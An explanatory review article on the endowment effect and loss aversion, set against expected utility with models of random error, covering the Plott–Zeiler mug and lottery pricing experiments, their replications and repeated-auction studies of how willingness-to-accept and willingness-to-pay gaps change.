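# The endowment effect and loss aversion in repeated risky choices, tested against expected utility

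## What expected utility, loss aversion and random error each predict

The endowment effect is people's tendency to value a thing more when they own it. Someone who would pay at most $50 for a concert ticket may refuse to sell it for less than $100 once they have it. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Its best-known symptom is that people refuse favourable bets. For example, many people decline a coin toss that pays $110 on heads and loses $100 on tails. Economists and psychologists have studied the two together since about 1980, largely because loss aversion seems to explain the endowment effect. If giving up the ticket feels like a loss, and losses count twice as much as gains, the owner will want a high price for it.

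Both observations also seem to contradict expected utility, the standard theory of risky choice in economics. Whether they do depends on what the theory predicts for the same task, including for people who make mistakes. The comparison is clearest when the thing held, bought or bet on is a lottery, an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities, because expected utility then gives it a definite value.

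### Expected utility and the small gap it leaves

Suppose a lottery L pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on up to xₙ. Its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where u is the person's utility function, a curve that turns money into satisfaction. A straight line makes the person indifferent to risk; a curve that flattens out as money grows makes the person risk averse. The sure amount that is exactly as good as the lottery is its certainty equivalent. For an even chance of $20 or nothing it is $10 if u is straight, and less if u bends.

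In the textbook version of expected utility, utility depends on total wealth, and ownership doesn't itself affect it. *What Explains Observed Reluctance to Trade?* (Zeiler, 2018) illustrates this with mugs. A person who is equally happy with one mug and $10 or with two mugs and $5 will pay $5 for the second mug, and will also give it up for $5. The lowest price at which the person would sell (willingness to accept, or WTA) therefore equals the highest price at which they would buy (willingness to pay, or WTP).

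Buying and selling prices differ slightly under expected utility because an owner is a little richer than a non-owner, and richer people can ask for more. Economists call this an income or wealth effect. With wealth w, the selling price (WTA) of a lottery L solves u(w + WTA) = EU(w + L), and the buying price (WTP) solves EU(w + L − WTP) = u(w). For someone with $10,000, logarithmic utility of wealth and a ticket that pays $20 or nothing on a coin toss, both prices are about $9.995 and differ by a tiny fraction of a cent. If the person's entire wealth were $100, the gap would still be only 4 cents ($9.54 against $9.50). Some experimenters remove this effect by giving buyers cash worth roughly as much as the sellers' goods.

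The gaps that people report are much larger. In a 1974 survey that Zeiler describes, duck hunters wanted $1,044 on average to give up a right to hunt on wetlands, but would pay only $247 to get one. The survey is weak evidence against the theory because no money changed hands and a hunting right has few close substitutes, while Zeiler's version of the standard prediction requires them. The lack of substitutes is much less of a problem with a lottery ticket for a few dollars, because money is a good substitute for a chance of winning money.

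The coin toss is similar. Over small sums any smooth utility curve is nearly a straight line, so the bet to win $110 or lose $100 is worth about $5. A person with logarithmic utility takes it whenever total wealth exceeds $1,100. A more sharply curved utility function can explain refusing the bet, but it also implies refusing much better ones. A person whose aversion to risk is the same at every level of wealth, and just strong enough to turn the bet down, must also refuse any coin toss that risks $800, however large the prize. Matthew Rabin made the general argument in 2000. As Sung and Wincelberg (2026) summarise it in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, even modest risk aversion over small stakes implies absurd risk aversion over large ones within expected utility.

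### The value function and λ

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, replaces total wealth with gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now. In the later version of Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, the value of a change x is

v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss

The exponents α and β curve the value function, so that going from $100 to $110 matters less than going from $0 to $10. The loss-aversion coefficient λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, so λ = 1 means they weigh the same and λ = 2 means that losing $10 hurts twice as much as winning $10 pleases.

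Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from 25 graduate students, who each received a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions. The median exponent was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. The students also stated the gain they would need to accept an even chance of winning it or losing a given amount. The median answers were $61 for a loss of $25, $101 for $50, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150, so the gain had to be about twice the loss. With the fitted values, the formula gives a required gain of about $251 for the $100 loss, not $202, so an estimate of λ depends a good deal on the curve fitted with it.

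The same study gives sharper evidence for a kink at the reference point. Students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger amount. The worse outcome was $30 lower in the second bet, and the median student wanted the better outcome to be $62 higher to make up for it. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every fixed amount, so that nobody could lose money. Now $29 was enough to make up for the same $30 drop. If people judged lotteries by total wealth, an extra $70 could hardly have made such a difference. The bets were hypothetical and there were few students, though Tversky and Kahneman argued from other experiments that real payment changes little.

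In prospect theory, people also distort probabilities, but this has little effect on a coin toss. The fitted weights for an even chance are about 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses. This difference makes people slightly more reluctant to bet, but it is far too small to double the weight of a loss.

### From λ to a gap between prices

The usual derivation of the endowment effect from loss aversion treats the good as riskless, like a mug. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, set it out in two lines. Let the good be worth G in units of utility and let u now be the utility of a change in money. A seller gains the price and loses the good, and the loss counts λ times, so the lowest acceptable price satisfies

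u(WTA) − λG = 0, which gives WTA = u⁻¹(λG)

A buyer gains the good and loses the price. Here the money is what counts λ times:

−λu(WTP) + G = 0, which gives WTP = u⁻¹(G/λ)

The notation u⁻¹ means "the amount of money whose utility is". WTA is above WTP exactly when λ is above 1. With u a straight line and a good worth $5, the prices are these:

| λ | WTA | WTP | WTA divided by WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
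| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 1 |
| 1.5 | $7.50 | $3.33 | 2.25 |
| 2 | $10.00 | $2.50 | 4 |
| 2.25 | $11.25 | $2.22 | 5.06 |

The ratio of selling price to buying price is λ squared, because loss aversion raises the selling price and lowers the buying price. The duck hunters' ratio of 4.2 therefore needs a λ of only about 2.1, close to what people show with coin tosses, so it is easy to see why the explanation caught on. The ratio changes if u is curved. With an exponent of 0.88 and λ = 2, it is 4.8 instead of 4. The ratio also depends on whether the buyer feels the price as a loss. Someone who regards $5 as ordinary spending will pay the full $5, and the ratio falls to λ.

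The formula can give implausible prices if it treats a lottery like a mug, with G as the lottery's expected utility. A person with λ = 2.25 and a ticket for an even chance of $20 would ask $22.50 for it, more than the ticket can ever pay. Chapman and colleagues note that treating a sure sum the same way implies an endowment effect for money itself, so the owner of a $5 note would want more than $5 for it. Partly for such reasons, later theories let the reference point itself be a lottery. In the versions Chapman and colleagues review, a higher λ still widens the gap and also makes people more reluctant to take mixed gambles, which can end in either a gain or a loss. People who show one effect strongly should therefore show the other strongly too.

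### Why choices need a model of error

People sometimes choose differently when they see the same pair of gambles again, but everything so far assumes that a person who prefers A to B always picks A. In *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories* (1989), Camerer gave business students a series of choices between gambles in which one pair appeared twice. Of 348 students, 31.6% switched their choice the second time. Real payment made no difference to the rate, but students switched less often when the pair reappeared sooner. The rate was 24.1% among those who saw it again after no more than three other pairs, and 13.3% when the two copies were adjacent, though only 30 students saw them that way. Camerer suspected that memory played a part, and some of the consistency at short range may come from students recalling their earlier answer.

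Other experiments give similar figures. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) asked people 100 pairwise questions on two occasions. *Stochastic expected utility theory* (Blavatskyy, 2007) reports that about 25% of the decisions were inconsistent. It also cites a rate of 26.5% from Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, and a range of 5 to 45%, depending on the problem, from George Wu.

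Without random error, expected utility and prospect theory both imply a reversal rate of zero, except where a person is exactly indifferent. Both theories are false in that form, so a test between them has to use a stochastic choice model, which gives the probability of each choice. Economists build these models in three main ways.

The simplest model of random error is a constant chance of a slip, or "tremble". The person knows which option is better but picks the other with probability e, which is the same in every problem. Two answers to the same question then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 25% corresponds to a slip in about 15% of choices. Wu's range of 5 to 45% is hard to reconcile with a single slip rate for all problems.

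The Fechner model, named after the nineteenth-century psychophysicist Gustav Fechner, ties the chance of error to the difficulty of the choice. The person compares the two utilities, but normally distributed noise blurs the comparison:

P(A over B) = Φ((U(A) − U(B))/σ)

Here U is expected utility, σ is the size of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If two options have equal utility, the person picks each 50% of the time. If A is better by a quarter of σ, the person picks it 60% of the time, rising to 84% for a difference of one σ and 98% for two. Mistakes are therefore most common when the wrong choice loses little utility, which seems right for many choices.

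The Fechner formula predicts poorly when one option is plainly better. *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a choice between an even chance of €20 or nothing and an even chance of €20 or 5 cents. The utilities barely differ, so the formula predicts that people will choose the worse lottery almost half the time, but hardly anyone would. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, 92 people made 45 choices twice. They changed 18.4% of their answers when neither option was plainly better, but when one option was at least as good in every respect and better in some, they picked the worse one in 13 cases out of 920.

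Random preferences avoid this by assuming that on each occasion a person draws a utility function at random from a set, some more cautious than others, and applies it without error. The probability of choosing A is the share of functions in the set that rank A higher. Every function ranks €20 or 5 cents above €20 or nothing, so the model predicts that nobody picks the worse lottery, and it needs an added occasional slip to explain the 13 cases where someone did. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, compared all three kinds of error and various combinations of them, under both expected utility and a rival theory with distorted probabilities.

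Loomes and colleagues later compared Fechner noise with random preferences in a way that did not depend on such lopsided choices. For each lottery, they asked people six times for the sure sum that was exactly as good, and six times for the chance of winning €120 that was exactly as good. Under Fechner noise, a lottery that is hard to judge should produce scattered answers to both questions, whereas under random preferences, the riskier of two lotteries should produce more scatter in the sums but less in the probabilities. They concluded that the usual Fechner assumptions did not suit individual decisions. They also found violations of transitivity (preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A) that they could not attribute to any kind of error, which is a problem for expected utility under any model of error.

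Researchers still use the Fechner formula because it is easy to estimate, but estimates made at one level of stakes may not hold at another. Sung and Wincelberg give the example of Anne and Bob, who both have standard utility curves. Anne is more risk averse than Bob, and her choices are less noisy. Offered a sure $8 or an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the safe option 60% of the time and Bob 57%. When all the amounts are tripled, the figures become 62% for Anne and 65% for Bob, so Anne now takes the safe option less often than Bob despite being more risk averse.

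### What error can and cannot explain

For a person whose utility is nearly linear, taking the 50-50 bet to win $110 or lose $100 is worth $5 more than declining it. The Fechner formula predicts that this person accepts 60% of the time with σ at $20 and 52% with σ at $100. No amount of noise brings acceptance below half. A constant slip rate gives the same limit as long as people are right more often than wrong. The limit also holds in Blavatskyy's variant, in which errors cannot push a lottery's value beyond its best or worst outcome, because the value of a 50-50 bet is midway between the two and the errors fall evenly on either side. Mixing people with different amounts of noise does not bring the group's average below half either, since each person accepts at least half the time.

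Random preferences can lead a majority to refuse a small, favorable bet only if more than half of the utility functions are concave enough to reject it, and Rabin's argument makes such functions hard to believe. Near-linear expected utility with random error can therefore explain a 40% refusal rate, but not a 60% rate in a large sample. The higher rate could reflect loss aversion, distrust of the experimenter or a habit of refusing bets, and a single refusal rate cannot distinguish between these explanations.

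A difference between two choice rates is weaker evidence against expected utility than a majority choosing against its prediction. The best-studied case is the common ratio effect, a form of the Allais paradox. People choose between a sure payment A and a larger, risky payment B, and then between C and D, which are A and B with every chance of winning scaled down by the same factor. Under expected utility, anyone who prefers A must prefer C. Scaling down the chances also scales down the difference in utility, so Fechner noise of constant size makes the second choice more erratic. If the utility of A exceeds that of B by one standard deviation of the noise, people choose A 84% of the time. If the chances are then cut to a quarter, the utility of C exceeds that of D by only a quarter of a standard deviation, and people choose C 60% of the time. Noise alone can therefore produce a drop of 24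 points that looks like a violation of expected utility.

In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) propose a stricter test, which counts a violation only when the option chosen more than half the time changes. They prove that this test is unbiased under all the main models of error. Of 143 experiments in a recent survey, 78% showed evidence consistent with the common ratio effect by the ordinary test. By the stricter test, 41% did and 7% went the opposite way, an imbalance that noise alone does not explain.

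Averaging over people with different preferences can make random error look like a change in preference. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding out whether someone prefers a safe option to a risky one: offering the choice, and asking for a price. If preferences are stable and errors symmetric, each person should favour the same option more than half the time under both methods, but the majority in a group can still switch. Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer the safe option, and favour it 90% of the time when choosing but only 55% of the time when pricing. The other 40 prefer the risky option, but favour the safe one by mistake 45% of the time when choosing and 10% when pricing. Overall, the group favours the safe option in 72% of choices but only 37% of prices, even though nobody's preference has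 changed.

Experimenters mostly measure the endowment effect with prices and loss aversion with choices, so it matters whether preferences shift with the method. In 70 to 80% of the experiments that O'Donoghue and colleagues collected, people looked more cautious when choosing than when pricing. Researchers had long taken this pattern as proof that preferences shift, but 80 to 90% of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences. When O'Donoghue and colleagues had both choices and prices from the same people, and assumed normal errors, they did reject stability in about four-fifths of 84 groupings, though the shift went in both directions about equally often. A single experiment probably needs both choices and prices from the same people to support conclusions about their preferences.

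Random errors that average zero make both WTA and WTP more variable, but they do not create a gap between the average selling price and the average buying price beyond the few cents due to the income effect. A larger gap would require errors that tend to raise sellers' prices and lower buyers' prices. People might make such errors if they mistake an unfamiliar pricing procedure for ordinary haggling, and practice could correct that mistake.

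### Kinds of repetition

"Repeated choice" covers several different arrangements. In the simplest, people answer the same question again without receiving a result, a payment or news of what others did in between. Any change in the answer is then noise, and we can estimate e or σ from how often answers change.

In a repeated market, people sell or buy the same kind of lottery over several rounds and usually see a price after each. Expected utility predicts at most a tiny gap between selling and buying prices in any round. Loss aversion predicts a gap in every round, unless practice in trading changes what people count as a loss. If the gap shrinks over the rounds, that may be because people have come to understand the procedure, because they are copying the price they saw, or because trading has changed what they count as a loss.

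When someone plays the same bet several times, the wins and losses add up, so the person is in effect choosing a different lottery. Two tosses of the bet to win $110 or lose $100 give a 1 in 4 chance of winning $220, a 1 in 2 chance of winning $10 and a 1 in 4 chance of losing $200, so the chance of losing money overall falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4. Someone with near-linear utility should accept one toss or two, and should not care how often they see the results. For a loss-averse person, it matters whether each toss counts separately or only the total counts.

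In experiments on learning from feedback, experimenters don't tell participants the probabilities. Participants pick an option, see what it pays, and pick again, often a hundred times or more. Their choices depend on the outcomes they happen to have seen as well as on their preferences. After a few early losses, even someone who weighs losses and gains equally may avoid a good option for the rest of the session and never find out that it was good.

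## Selling and buying mugs and lottery tickets after training

In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published the mug experiments that made the endowment effect famous. In the first, 22 of 44 students at Cornell University received a coffee mug that cost $6 in the university shop. On a list of prices in 50-cent steps, each owner marked those at which they would sell, and each of the other students marked those at which they would buy. The experimenters carried out trades at the price where supply met demand. Because they gave out the mugs without regard to who liked them, about half the mugs, or 11, should have changed hands. The four rounds produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted $5.25 in every round, and the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75.

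Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler checked whether the students understood the market. Before trading mugs, the same students traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a stated sum, which differed from person to person. The number of trades almost exactly matched the prediction, so the students could handle the procedure when they knew what an item was worth to them. With mugs, they had to work out the value themselves, and people who have to do that may fall back on habits from ordinary buying and selling.

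### How honest pricing works, and how people misread it

Most later experiments use a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed in 1964. For a seller it runs as follows:

1. The seller states the lowest price they would accept.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random, without regard to what the seller stated.
3. If the random price is at least as high as the stated one, the seller hands over the good and receives the random price. Otherwise the seller keeps the good.

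Suppose a mug is worth $5 to its owner. If she asks $7 and the random price is $6, she keeps a $5 mug when she could have had $6. If she asks $4 and the random price is $4.50, she sells a $5 mug for $4.50. Asking $5 avoids both mistakes and never leaves her worse off, because her asking price determines only whether she sells, not how much she gets. A buyer should state the true value for the same reason. The argument also applies to lotteries if people maximise expected utility, but Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that it can fail for people who distort probabilities.

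In ordinary bargaining, a seller who names her true minimum makes no profit. Suppose she thinks the experimenter will pay her own asking price a, provided that it is no higher than a random price between $0 and M. If the mug is worth v to her, her expected profit is

(a − v)(M − a)/M

which is highest at a = (v + M)/2. A buyer who makes the same mistake does best by offering v/2. With v = $5 and M = $10, the seller asks $7.50 and the buyer offers $2.50, although the mug is worth exactly the same to both. A simple misreading of the rules can therefore produce a threefold gap, with no loss aversion at all.

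People do make mistakes of this kind. Timothy Cason and Charles Plott gave 245 people a card worth exactly $2 and asked for a selling price. Only about one in six came within 5 cents of $2. Most of the errors were too high, and people asked for more when the range of random prices went higher, as the formula implies. *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation* (Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick, 2026) reports the same pattern from a first experiment, in which the value of the good was fixed but the average selling price rose each time the researchers raised the top of the range.

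### The gap in mug prices disappears

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect"*, tried to remove every misunderstanding that earlier experimenters had worried about. Nobody had a good theory of which ones mattered, so they used all the precautions together. The experimenter used worked examples to explain why students did best by stating their true value, and showed them how to find it by starting at 1 cent and going up until the money and the item seemed equally good. Students collected their earnings in sealed envelopes from someone who didn't know what was inside, so nobody could link a person to a payoff. They had two unpaid practice rounds, and most then did 14 paid rounds with lotteries before the mug round.

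When Plott and Zeiler followed the older procedure, they replicated the earlier result, with a median asking price of $4.50 and a median offer of $1.50. With all the precautions in place, 38 sellers asked $5.56 on average and 36 buyers offered $6.62. The medians were $5 and $6, so the difference was, if anything, the opposite of an endowment effect. Prices varied a lot from person to person, so a sample of 74 can't rule out sellers asking 50 cents more than buyers offer, but it makes a gap of $2.50 or $3, like the one at Cornell, very unlikely.

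A second challenge to the endowment effect concerned swaps. In a 1989 experiment by Knetsch, about nine in ten students kept whichever they were given, a mug or a chocolate bar. Plott and Zeiler argued in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory* (2005; journal version 2007) that the students were responding to cues about the goods. For example, an experimenter who calls the mug a gift may make it seem more valuable, or make swapping it seem rude. When Plott and Zeiler removed such cues, the reluctance to swap disappeared. This and the pricing experiment both show that owning something for a few minutes isn't enough by itself to produce the effect reliably, though neither shows which precaution eliminated it.

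### The lottery rounds

The abstract of the 2005 paper stated that the experiments used both lotteries and mugs and that there was no gap under the improved procedures, but the gap was absent only for mugs. The 74 students had also priced lotteries, first as sellers and later as buyers, and there was a clear gap between their selling and buying prices. Plott and Zeiler mentioned the lottery prices only in a footnote, which warned that they were contaminated, but gave them to anyone who asked.

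The averages below come from the individual prices in an appendix to *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (Plott and Zeiler, 2010). Each student sold four lotteries with sizeable prizes in rounds 7 to 10, then bought the same four in rounds 11 to 14 with $1 added to every outcome. A sure extra dollar should raise the buying price by $1, so the last column subtracts it.

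| Lottery | Students | Expected value | Average WTA | Average WTP, less $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of $7 | 36 | $4.90 | $4.81 | $3.86 |
| 30% chance of $7 | 38 | $2.10 | $2.67 | $1.41 |
| 40% chance of $5 | 36 | $2.00 | $2.68 | $1.63 |
| 60% chance of $5 | 38 | $3.00 | $2.80 | $2.10 |
| Even chance to win $8 or lose $4 | 74 | $2.00 | $2.77 | $2.05 |
| 30% chance of $10 | 36 | $3.00 | $3.86 | $3.24 |
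| 70% chance of $10 | 38 | $7.00 | $6.78 | $6.03 |

Sellers asked for more than buyers offered in every row. Across all 296 pairs of prices, sellers asked for $3.65 on average and buyers offered $2.80, a gap of about 85 cents. Under expected utility, the gap should be at most a fraction of a cent.

The results for the lottery that could lose money are also hard to reconcile with loss aversion. If losses count twice as much as gains and utility is otherwise linear, an even chance to win $8 or lose $4 is worth nothing, and its owner should be willing to sell it for a few cents. The median seller asked $2, its expected value, and the median buyer bid the same amount. One possible reason is that the students already had a show-up fee and some winnings, so a $4 loss may have felt like a smaller gain.

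Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in a comment with the same title as the 2005 paper, drew attention to the lottery prices and repeated both tasks. They used computerised instructions and prizes in pounds, and participants could not lose money in any of the larger lotteries. They again found no gap between selling and buying prices for mugs, but selling prices for lottery tickets again tended to be higher than buying prices. Among 100 people, the median ratio of selling to buying price, after a similar adjustment, was 1.26, 1.16, 1.00 and 1.11 for the four larger lotteries, and three of these ratios were significantly above 1.

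The corresponding average ratios were higher, at 1.53, 1.37, 1.11 and 1.46, but an average of ratios exaggerates the gap when prices are noisy. For example, if someone is equally likely to say $2 or $4, whether selling or buying, their average selling and buying prices are the same, but the four possible ratios are 1, 1, 2 and ½, which average 1.125. This kind of random error doesn't raise the median ratio or the differences between average prices in the table.

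### Plott and Zeiler's defence

Plott and Zeiler answered that the lottery rounds were meant to teach the pricing procedure, not to measure a gap, and conceded that the abstract should have described them as training. Every student sold before buying, so anyone who asked too much at first and then learned to do better would show a gap for that reason alone. The experimenter also corrected mistakes and answered questions publicly during the rounds. The theory they were testing, loss aversion from a fixed reference point, covered riskless goods such as mugs, and the versions that cover lotteries appeared later.

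Plott and Zeiler also argued that people misunderstand chance, and that the same person can do so differently when selling a lottery than when buying it. Some prices only make sense if the person is nearly sure how the lottery will turn out. In the data of Isoni and colleagues, 7.3% of selling prices for the larger lotteries were at or above the highest possible prize, and 1.8% were at or below the lowest. For buying prices, the figures were 3.8% and 14%. The 2005 students showed the same asymmetry. Plott and Zeiler suggested that being asked to sell makes people expect the good outcome, while being asked to buy makes them expect the bad one.

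They also pointed out that the prices were unsettled. Only 38% of buyers in the replication, and 23% in the original, bid below expected value for all four of the larger lotteries, and very few always bid exactly expected value or always bid above it. About 23% of the prices for "lotteries" that paid a fixed sum for certain were wrong in the replication, compared with 3.4% in the original.

### How much the defence explains

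The prices give some support to the learning argument. The average gap between each selling round and its matching buying round fell from $1.11 to $0.87, $0.72 and finally $0.69 as students gained experience, even though the last lotteries were worth the most. The final gap was still far from zero. Because the lotteries differed between rounds and nobody bought first, this is only a rough guide to what more practice would do. Experiments with repeated trading are better suited to that question.

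The lottery gap is harder to blame on the pricing procedure. The students had completed six paid rounds before they sold the first of the larger lotteries. Plott and Zeiler counted mug prices as good evidence even from the 26 of 74 students who priced the mug before any paid round. The students also priced fixed sums correctly about 97% of the time, whereas someone who treated the task as haggling should have asked more than 20 cents for a ticket that paid 20 cents for certain. A few may have known the right answer by rote, but as a group they had clearly learned how to price things when they knew what they were worth.

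Plott and Zeiler tested their idea about beliefs about chance by removing everyone who gave an extreme price for the lottery being analysed. In the replication, the median ratios for the four lotteries fell to 1.16, 1.04, 1.00 and 1.03, and only the first two remained significantly above 1. In the original data they fell less, from 1.20 to 1.15 for the first lottery, 1.20 to 1.17 for the second and 1.04 to 1.00 for the last. The ratio for the lottery with a possible loss stayed at 1.03 because nobody was removed from that comparison. All four gaps in the original data remained statistically significant by Plott and Zeiler's test, which uses the whole set of paired prices and so can detect a difference even when the median ratio is 1.

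This test is biased towards a smaller gap because it mostly removes sellers with very high prices and buyers with very low ones. Removing them would reduce a gap of any origin, including loss aversion. An extreme price also doesn't have to come from a mistaken belief. In the simple formula that treats a lottery like a mug, the owner of a 70% chance of $7 asks for at least $7 once λ reaches about 1.43. Plott and Zeiler allowed for this possibility and called their account a conjecture. Neither team asked sellers and buyers how likely they thought each prize was, which would be necessary to settle the question.

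It is also unclear why the students' selling and buying prices differed for lotteries but not for mugs. Isoni and colleagues suggested that buyers who have received a cash fee may not feel spending it as a loss. Plott and Zeiler replied that one experiment had found no gap for mugs without such a fee, and another had found a gap with one. The same students had the same fee when they priced lotteries, so the fee can't easily explain the difference.

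### Whether the gap needs a misunderstanding

The mug result now looks less secure than it did in 2011. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, followed the Plott and Zeiler design and found that the mug gap persisted after training, even among people who had never made a plainly bad choice in the practice rounds. Fehr and colleagues also found a gap with USB sticks and reproduced the lottery gap, which has now appeared in all three experiments.

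Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber tested the role of misunderstanding most directly, in Zurich in 2014. Each of 139 students was either a buyer or a seller throughout. They first priced a card worth exactly 8.50 Swiss francs, using a list of 21 possible prices, and had to work out their earnings at each one. They then did the same with a box of chocolates. About 70% priced the card correctly, far more than in Cason and Plott's experiment, and its average selling and buying prices were close, at 9.01 and 8.43 francs. For the chocolates, the average selling price was 8.62 francs and the average buying price was 4.78.

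Bartling, Engl and Weber then looked only at the 81 students who had priced the card correctly and had got every payoff right at the first attempt, for both the card and the chocolates. These students asked 7.65 francs for the chocolates as sellers and offered 4.63 as buyers, so most of the gap remained. Students who had failed one of the checks asked 9.91 francs, so confusion probably inflates selling prices, but a large gap can arise without it. The experiment doesn't show what causes the rest. People may be unsure what a box of chocolates is worth to them, and may ask for more when selling and offer less when buying as a margin of safety.

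Uncertainty about taste explains the gap between selling and buying prices less well when the good is a lottery, because the prizes are money and the experimenter states the odds. The lottery gap is far larger than expected utility allows, even with random errors that average zero. It is therefore evidence against the theory, at least for people with limited practice, whichever side is right about its cause. If Plott and Zeiler are right, people fail to use the probabilities they were given. A risk-neutral person would set the average prices for the 30% chance of $7 if the chance were 38% when selling and 20% when buying. Expected utility with the stated odds does not allow this shift, although a defender of the theory could call it an error that better teaching would correct.

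The evidence for loss aversion is weaker. In the original lottery rounds, the average selling price was 1.30 times the average buying price. By the simple formula, that ratio implies a λ of 1.14, or 1.30 if buyers don't feel the price as a loss. Tversky and Kahneman's median was 2.25, so even if loss aversion caused the entire lottery gap, it would be much milder here than in the usual estimates.

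## Selling and buying lotteries in repeated markets

Plott and Zeiler's students priced each of the larger lotteries only once as sellers and once as buyers, so the gap between their WTA and WTP might have disappeared with more practice pricing the same lottery. Lindsay (2008) reviewed 14 studies of repeated markets in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Experience on Loss Aversion* and found that the gap closed or narrowed in most of them.

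This seems to support expected utility, at least as a description of experienced people, unless they were only copying the prices they saw.

### The auctions and the early results

Most of the experiments use a type of auction that William Vickrey described in 1961. In a kth-price buying auction, everyone bids for one unit. The kth-highest bid sets the price, and the k − 1 people who bid more buy at that price. In a selling auction, the kth-lowest asking price sets the price, and the k − 1 people who asked for less sell at that price. The person who sets the price doesn't trade, so people do best by bidding or asking their true value, as in the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure.

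In an early experiment, published in 1987, Don Coursey, John Hovis and William Schulze asked people how much they would demand to taste a bitter liquid or pay to avoid it. The gap between the two prices shrank over five to ten rounds. In 1994 Jason Shogren and colleagues found that the gap for chocolate bars and mugs closed within five rounds, but a gap for safer food remained after 20. They argued that this was because health, unlike chocolate and mugs, has no close substitutes. By that reasoning, the gap should also close for lottery tickets with small money prizes.

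### Three ways for a gap to shrink

In 1996 Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, incentives and time to reflect before they can act on them. On this view, their first prices contain mistakes that fade with experience. If their underlying preferences satisfy expected utility, the gap between their selling and buying prices fades too.

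Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), considered how a market could teach people this. The most plausible way is market discipline, in which people correct the errors that cost them money. Suppose a lottery is worth £3 to a buyer. If she bids £5 and the price is £4, she pays £1 too much and has a reason to bid less next time. If she bids £2 and the price is £2.50, she misses a bargain and has a reason to bid more. But if she bids £2 and the price is £4, her mistake costs her nothing, because she wouldn't want to buy at £4 anyway, so she can keep bidding £2 indefinitely.

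The rival account, shaping, is that people who are unsure what a lottery is worth take the last price as a hint and move their valuations towards it. The price is the only number on the screen, but it is a poor hint because it reflects other people's taste for risk.

A median-price auction can separate these accounts. Suppose five people bid £1, £2, £3, £4 and £5, so the price is £3. If everyone then moves halfway towards £3, the bids become £2, £2.50, £3, £3.50 and £4, and the price is still £3. Drifting towards past prices therefore can't close a gap between buyers' and sellers' market prices. Market discipline works on the people whose values are near the price, so it should eventually close that gap, though not necessarily the gap in everyone else's bids. If practice fully reveals people's preferences, the gap should disappear from all the bids, and irrelevant price cues should have no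 lasting influence.

### Second-price and ninth-price auctions

Many of the early experiments used second-price auctions, which produce a high price for buyers and a low one for sellers. Suppose ten people value a mug at $1, $2 and so on up to $10, and would name the same price whether buying or selling. Their average price is $5.50 in both cases, so there is no gap between buying and selling prices. The table shows the price each auction would produce, and the new average if everyone then moved their own price a quarter of the way towards the auction price.

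| Auction | Who trades | Price | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, buying | Highest bidder | $9 | $6.38 |
| Second-price, selling | Lowest asker | $2 | $4.63 |
| Ninth-price, buying | Eight highest bidders | $2 | $4.63 |
| Ninth-price, selling | Eight lowest askers | $9 | $6.38 |

Shaping in a second-price auction raises bids and lowers asks, so it would shrink an endowment effect regardless of its cause. In a ninth-price auction, shaping would create an endowment effect.

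Knetsch, Tang and Thaler ran both auctions for mugs in 2001, in groups of ten. Over six rounds of the second-price auction, bids rose and asks fell until the gap between them closed, which alone would suggest that people were discovering their preferences. But in the ninth-price auction, bids fell, asks rose and the gap widened. The best bid is the same under both rules, so expected utility predicts the same average prices in both auctions, even if people make random errors that average zero.

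Shaping doesn't explain everything either. In another experiment by Shogren and colleagues, published in 2001, a random draw decided which bid set the price, so the price was no longer systematically high for buyers or low for sellers. The gap for chocolate and mugs still closed within ten rounds. It persisted for ten rounds when the same researchers used the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure, in which the price doesn't depend on anyone's bid, so repetition alone was evidently not enough to close it.

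### Lottery prices round by round

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden's 2003 experiment used median-price auctions for two lotteries, a 20% chance and an 80% chance of £12. Each auction ran for six rounds, and nobody played out a lottery until the end. As market discipline predicts, the gap between individual asks and bids narrowed but generally persisted, while the gap in market prices vanished (Isoni, 2011, *The Willingness-To-Accept/Willingness-To-Pay Disparity in Repeated Markets*).

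In the same experiment, people's valuations also drifted towards the price their own group produced, an effect called shaping. Most people had the 80% lottery in some groups and the 20% lottery in others, so two people with identical tickets could see very different prices.

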